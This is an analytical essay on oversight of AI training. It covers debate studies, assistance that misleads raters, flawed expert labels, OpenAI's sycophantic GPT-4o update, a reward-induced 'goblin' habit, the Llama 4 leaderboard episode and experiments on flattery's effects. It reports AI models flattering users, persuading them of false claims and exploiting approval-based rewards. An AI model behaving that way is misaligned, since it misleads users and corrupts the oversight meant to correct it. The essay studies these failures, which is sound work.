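A rater in ordinary RLHF usually reads an answer along with arguments for it. In a debate, a second model argues for a different answer. If people accept an answer after reading only the arguments for it, then reject it after reading the arguments against it, one of the two judgments must be wrong. Experiments on questions with known answers show which judgment is usually wrong.

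*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had judges answer reading questions from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used later, without access to the story. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers and quoted the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

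Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. People who can read the story score about 89%. At least when a language model was the judge, choosing the most persuasive arguments lowered accuracy with a single consultant and raised it with two debaters. The drop with a single consultant resembles what RLHF can do when it optimizes for approval.

The verified quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues note, without them a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. Two newer studies removed the hidden text and had people judge claims about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known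 scientific and technological developments, and its experiments had 507 participants. The table shows accuracy before and after each kind of help. For the first study, "before" means the separate test without help.

| Study | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

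Debate did better in all three, but the result in the last row is less clear. The percentages imply groups of about 80 and 92 people. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so some of its gain may be luck. Its final score was 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, with a standard error of about 8 points.

Hearing one side can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, as consultancy did in the COVID-19 study. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models persuaded people who were unsure of an answer equally well of true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive only to people already confident of the truth. A persuasive explanation from the policy, or from another model that defends its output, is therefore a poor way to improve a judge.

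In Carro and colleagues' study, combining judges' votes after a debate helped more than having the judges talk to one another. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 65.3% accuracy, while discussion barely changed accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Results were mixed when language models replaced the human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

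### Help that makes raters worse

Average accuracy can hide the harm an assistant does when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an assistant that searched the web for evidence about a sentence written by an AI model, then gave a verdict and an explanation. They tested nine ways of showing this material to raters and compared each with giving raters no assistance. Their main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where it was right only about 60% of the time.

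Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time on these sentences. Showing them search results and quoted evidence, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. The evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the assistant's own verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% accuracy when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy showed no clear benefit. A write-up for each side, much like a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt, and raters may have ignored it. Once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered their accuracy.

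Time and access to sources don't guarantee better judgment either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. So more time might not have corrected Wen and colleagues' time-limited raters. In another study by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

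Assistance can raise people's accuracy without making them better judges. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to hard questions, with short explanations. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it got wrong. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct answers rather than catching errors.

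Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into smaller parts and asking people about the parts the model was unsure of. This helped with reading questions but not with detecting deception, presumably because the parts were about the content of a conversation and not about whether an AI was deceiving anyone. If people still approve of an output after this kind of help, it may be because the help addressed the wrong flaw.

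Judges may also notice a problem and leave their rating unchanged. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. A researcher should therefore record both the flaws people find and the ratings they give.

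A shared assistant can also make judges agree without making them right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the research paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish a general effect, but they show why agreement among assisted judges needs an independent check.

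### When the gold label is wrong

When experts re-judge the outputs, their mistakes distort the measured false positive rate, even if those mistakes are random. Suppose that 40 of 100 outputs are bad, and ordinary raters accept 10 of the bad ones and all 60 good ones. Their true false positive rate, the share of bad outputs they accept, is 10/40, or 25%. Now suppose the experts' labels are used as the gold standard, but the experts mislabel 10% of each group at random. They label 42 outputs bad, including 6 good ones. The ordinary raters accepted 15 of those 42, so their measured false positive rate is about 36%.

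The experts then call 42 outputs bad, of which 36 are bad and 6 are good. The raters accepted 9 of the 36 bad outputs and all 6 good ones, so the measured false positive rate is 15/42, about 36%. This counts the raters' 6 correct acceptances as errors because the experts misjudged those outputs.

If the experts' error rate e is known, a researcher can correct for it. Let A be the number of accepted outputs that the experts call bad, and B the number of accepted outputs that they call good. The estimated number of bad outputs that raters accepted is

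[ (1 − e)A − eB ] / (1 − 2e).

With A = 15, B = 55 and e = 0.1, the formula gives 10. For all the outputs, of which the experts called 42 bad and 58 good, the same formula gives 40 bad. Dividing 10 by 40 recovers the true rate of 25%.

The correction also matters when comparing a policy before and after training. Suppose training halves the number of bad outputs to 20, and raters still accept a quarter of them, along with all 80 good ones. With the same expert error rate, the measured false positive rate rises from 36% to 48%. Uncorrected labels therefore make it look as though the policy has learned to mislead people, even though it has improved and its bad outputs are no more convincing than before.

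All of this assumes that the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the raters'. Random expert mistakes make the raters look worse than they are, but mistakes the two groups share make the raters look better. Suppose the experts make only four mistakes, all on bad outputs that also fooled the raters. They call 36 outputs bad, and the raters accepted 6 of those, so the measured rate is 17%.

One way to estimate e is to have two experts label the same outputs. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, they will agree on 82% of outputs. This method misses mistakes the experts share, which only an outside check, such as the actual result of a decision, can reveal.

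*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes such a check with A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and measures which does better. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running these tests predicted the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and were no more accurate when highly confident. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

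The paper attributes the vote's failure to errors the experts share. That failure alone doesn't establish this, because pooling independent guesses wouldn't have helped either. But the result shows that experience in a field isn't enough to make someone's verdict a gold label.

### When experts disagree

Many tasks have no such check, and a researcher can measure only how often experts agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* for AI safety research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, with four scoring each one. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

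Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, a researcher's strongly confident preferences matched those of researchers from the other pair 68% of the time. The final benchmark has 92 comparisons, each based on the judgment of a confident researcher whose scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts match these labels 77% of the time.

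Agreement depended more on confidence than on discussion. Across preferences of all confidence levels, agreement with researchers outside the pair was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. Discussion raised agreement much more in Stiennon and colleagues' project, but they measured it between the people who had talked to each other. Comparing experts with researchers outside their pair is a harder and better test, because two people can persuade each other to make the same mistake.

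The 77% agreement figure is a rough estimate. Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a comparison, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The researchers also worked quickly, spending 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on every 15 proposals. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that ten minutes per proposal was too little time to form a considered opinion.

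If the disagreement came only from independent random errors, 77% agreement would mean that each expert was wrong about 13% of the time. In the example with 40 bad outputs, that error rate would raise the measured false positive rate from 25% to 39%. The 77% applies only to comparisons with a clear preference, so the experts' labels would be much less reliable on a typical pair of proposals.

But much of the disagreement wasn't random error. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons that came up in the discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time or better information can correct these mistakes. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. In those cases someone may be wrong, but nobody can tell yet who it is.

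In another 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. This is a difference of taste, so there is no error for a correction formula to remove. The same problem arises when experts reject work that ordinary raters like. A patient may prefer a plain answer to the precise one a doctor wants, and that isn't a misjudgment if the plain answer is also accurate.

A researcher can test whether the original raters made a mistake or just have different preferences from the experts by asking the experts to name a specific flaw, checking that it is real, and showing it to the raters. If the raters then reject the output, they had misjudged it by their own standards. If they understand the flaw and still prefer the output, the experts probably want something different. The test should include some invented flaws, because raters who change their minds just as often in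 response to these are deferring to the experts.

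## Evidence from deployed chatbots

When a deployed chatbot develops an unwanted behavior, researchers usually have no new panel of raters, answer key or control group. They have to rely on what the developer publishes, public votes, and later experiments on similar behavior. This evidence is messier than that from a planned study, but it concerns systems that people use.

Deployment also changes who judges the model's answers. Hired raters follow written instructions and often judge other people's conversations, while users judge their own, without instructions and only when they feel like it. Users know better than any rater what they wanted, but they also have more reason to enjoy being told they are right. A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was correct or just that it was pleasant.

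### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

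OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

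Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

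### Applying the three verdicts

The users in the A/B test approved, but the testers had doubts. If we take the testers' view as the gold label, this looks like human misjudgment that the reward reproduced. We have some basis for using their view because they judged by OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

The A/B test worked a bit like a fresh panel drawn from the original raters, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of judgment that the new reward was based on. If the reward had badly mispredicted those clicks, users should have disliked the new version, and they apparently didn't. However, OpenAI published no numbers, so the reward may still have predicted a much larger improvement than users reported. The test also could not reveal a mistake that users shared with the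 reward.

Users' approval also may not have lasted. OpenAI reversed course after two days of watching usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Someone who likes one flattering answer may tire of the flattery after a few days, and OpenAI's first explanation says the company hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If users' approval did fade, they had misjudged the model by their own later standards. But the people who complained may also have been different people from those in the A/B test.

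The weighting of the rewards could matter as much as either error. Suppose the primary reward takes 0.2 points off a flattering reply, while the thumbs reward adds 0.3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reply loses 0.10 points overall. With equal weights, it gains 0.05. At the theoretical optimum with a KL penalty of 0.05, the odds of flattery would fall to about a seventh of their starting value in the first case and rise 2.7-fold in the second. The weights would therefore determine whether flattery became more or less common, even if both rewards predicted their own judges perfectly.

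So the evidence suggests that training exploited human approval, but it isn't decisive. OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published retraining runs that leave out one change at a time. It also hasn't said how it turned clicks into a reward for new replies, which no user had yet rated. Doing so requires some kind of prediction, which could have exaggerated how much users like flattery.

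### A habit traced to one reward

A year later OpenAI published a more thorough investigation of a less serious problem. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The first clue was that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

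The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI attributes the spread to some of the rewarded outputs going back into the supervised fine-tuning data, which taught later models the habit directly. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy setting but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples of them in its fine-tuning data.

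This is good evidence about which reward was responsible, but weaker evidence about why that reward favored goblins, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from people's choices, and no panel compared the outputs. People who want a playful assistant might like occasional mentions of goblins. The outputs with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways. Scoring pairs of outputs that differ only in whether they use "goblin" or a plainer word would show how much the word itself raised the reward, and having people judge the same pairs would show whether the reward matched their preferences.

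OpenAI could run the same audit on flattery by comparing how each reward signal scores flattering and plain replies to the same prompts. Neither of its accounts of the GPT-4o update reports such an audit.

### Votes without a reward model

Public leaderboards rank chatbots by people's votes. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), visitors vote without knowing which models they are comparing. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to score each chatbot. A developer may use a reward model to prepare its entry, but people cast the votes, so a high score can't come from a reward model mispredicting how people vote.

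When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version", according to the announcement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model lacked its expressive, emoji-filled replies, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and changed its policies.

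heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had labeled its Llama 4 entry experimental and that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized models. Neowin reported that the unmodified version ranked below months-old rivals when LMArena tested it. In an interview Willison also quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the released model wasn't tuned for the leaderboard, "so it's further down".

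The voters really did prefer the tuned version's replies, so this wasn't reward-model error. The open question is whether they were right to. One way to start on it is to ask how much of a model's score comes from style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the leaderboard's formula:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ).

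Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z measures how the two replies differ in length or in their number of headers, bold passages or lists, and each γ measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, z is based on the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens give a ratio of 0.02 when the replies have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

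Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The Decoder reported that the same control moved Meta's experimental entry from second place to fifth. Arena later also controlled for emoji counts and tone, which a language model classified, and Meta's entry fell in that ranking too. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.

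The drop after style control can overstate or understate how much voters were fooled. A longer reply may contain an explanation that the reader needed, in which case the adjustment removes credit for real quality as well as for padding. Li and colleagues warn about this because their data are observational. The adjustment can also leave misjudgment in place, because voters can be misled by a short, plain reply that is confidently wrong.

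The replies lack a gold label. Wu and Aji built one into *Style Over Substance* by having crowdworkers and experts compare answers with deliberate flaws. Experts could also check the replies in LMArena's published battles. If voters often chose the tuned model's reply when it was wrong and the rival's was right, they misjudged it. If the two replies were equally accurate and voters preferred the friendlier one, their choice was a matter of taste.

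A high rank can also come from luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. It showed that developers get inflated ratings when they can test many variants and publish only the best score. If 27 equally good variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, even without any error by a reward model or voter. Singh and colleagues also found that training on the site's data raised a model's win rate on a test set of similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

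### What flattery does to users' judgment

The GPT-4o episode and the leaderboard don't show whether people approve of flattery that harms their own judgment. Several controlled experiments have tested this more directly.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed that person's actions or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them.

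Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, where Cheng and colleagues compared trust, trusted the affirming chatbot 6% to 9% more than the other one. After the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. A warmer, more human style did not significantly change the quality ratings or people's judgments of the dispute, which suggests that the effects came from the agreement itself.

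The imagined disputes come closest to showing human misjudgment, because the forum's verdict on them can serve as a gold label, though a debatable one. The live chats have no such label because nobody else judged who was right in those conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason to feel better about what they did. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from disapproving replies that made people too hard on themselves.

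People may also knowingly choose flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice is reasonable for someone who wants company, but it becomes a problem when a developer treats it as evidence that the advice was good.

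A task with a known answer makes the harm easier to measure. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers are even. People typically guess that the numbers increase by two, and a chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 as its next example supports this guess without testing it. Of the people who saw randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used a chatbot with no special instructions about which examples to give.

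Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would become more confident in a wrong guess this way if they believed the examples were unbiased. Flattering language was not the main problem, since people whose chatbot had instructions to praise them found the rule 11.8% of the time. The experiment measured people's confidence in the rule, not their approval of the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether they would have rated the unhelpful examples highly.

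Other results are more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, from forecasting the stock market to dividing money with a stranger. Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination. Yet talking to it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with correct answers, and on average moved their choices away from their first inclination. A version instructed to be more supportive lost the second benefit. Users rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points out of 5.

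This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but they compared a chatbot about as affirming as those on the market with one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with an unusually flattering one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) covered the whole range with four versions of one model. In discussions with 200 people, the version told to put accuracy first got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, while the two flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. In a separate benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%.

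Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than rewarded wrong answers. The three studies together suggest that people prefer a fairly agreeable chatbot to a critical one and gain nothing from more flattery. If so, a policy trained on an accurate prediction of users' approval should become fairly agreeable and then stop becoming more so. A policy that flatters people more than they like is probably exploiting an error in the reward, or learned from clicks that people made before they tired of the flattery.
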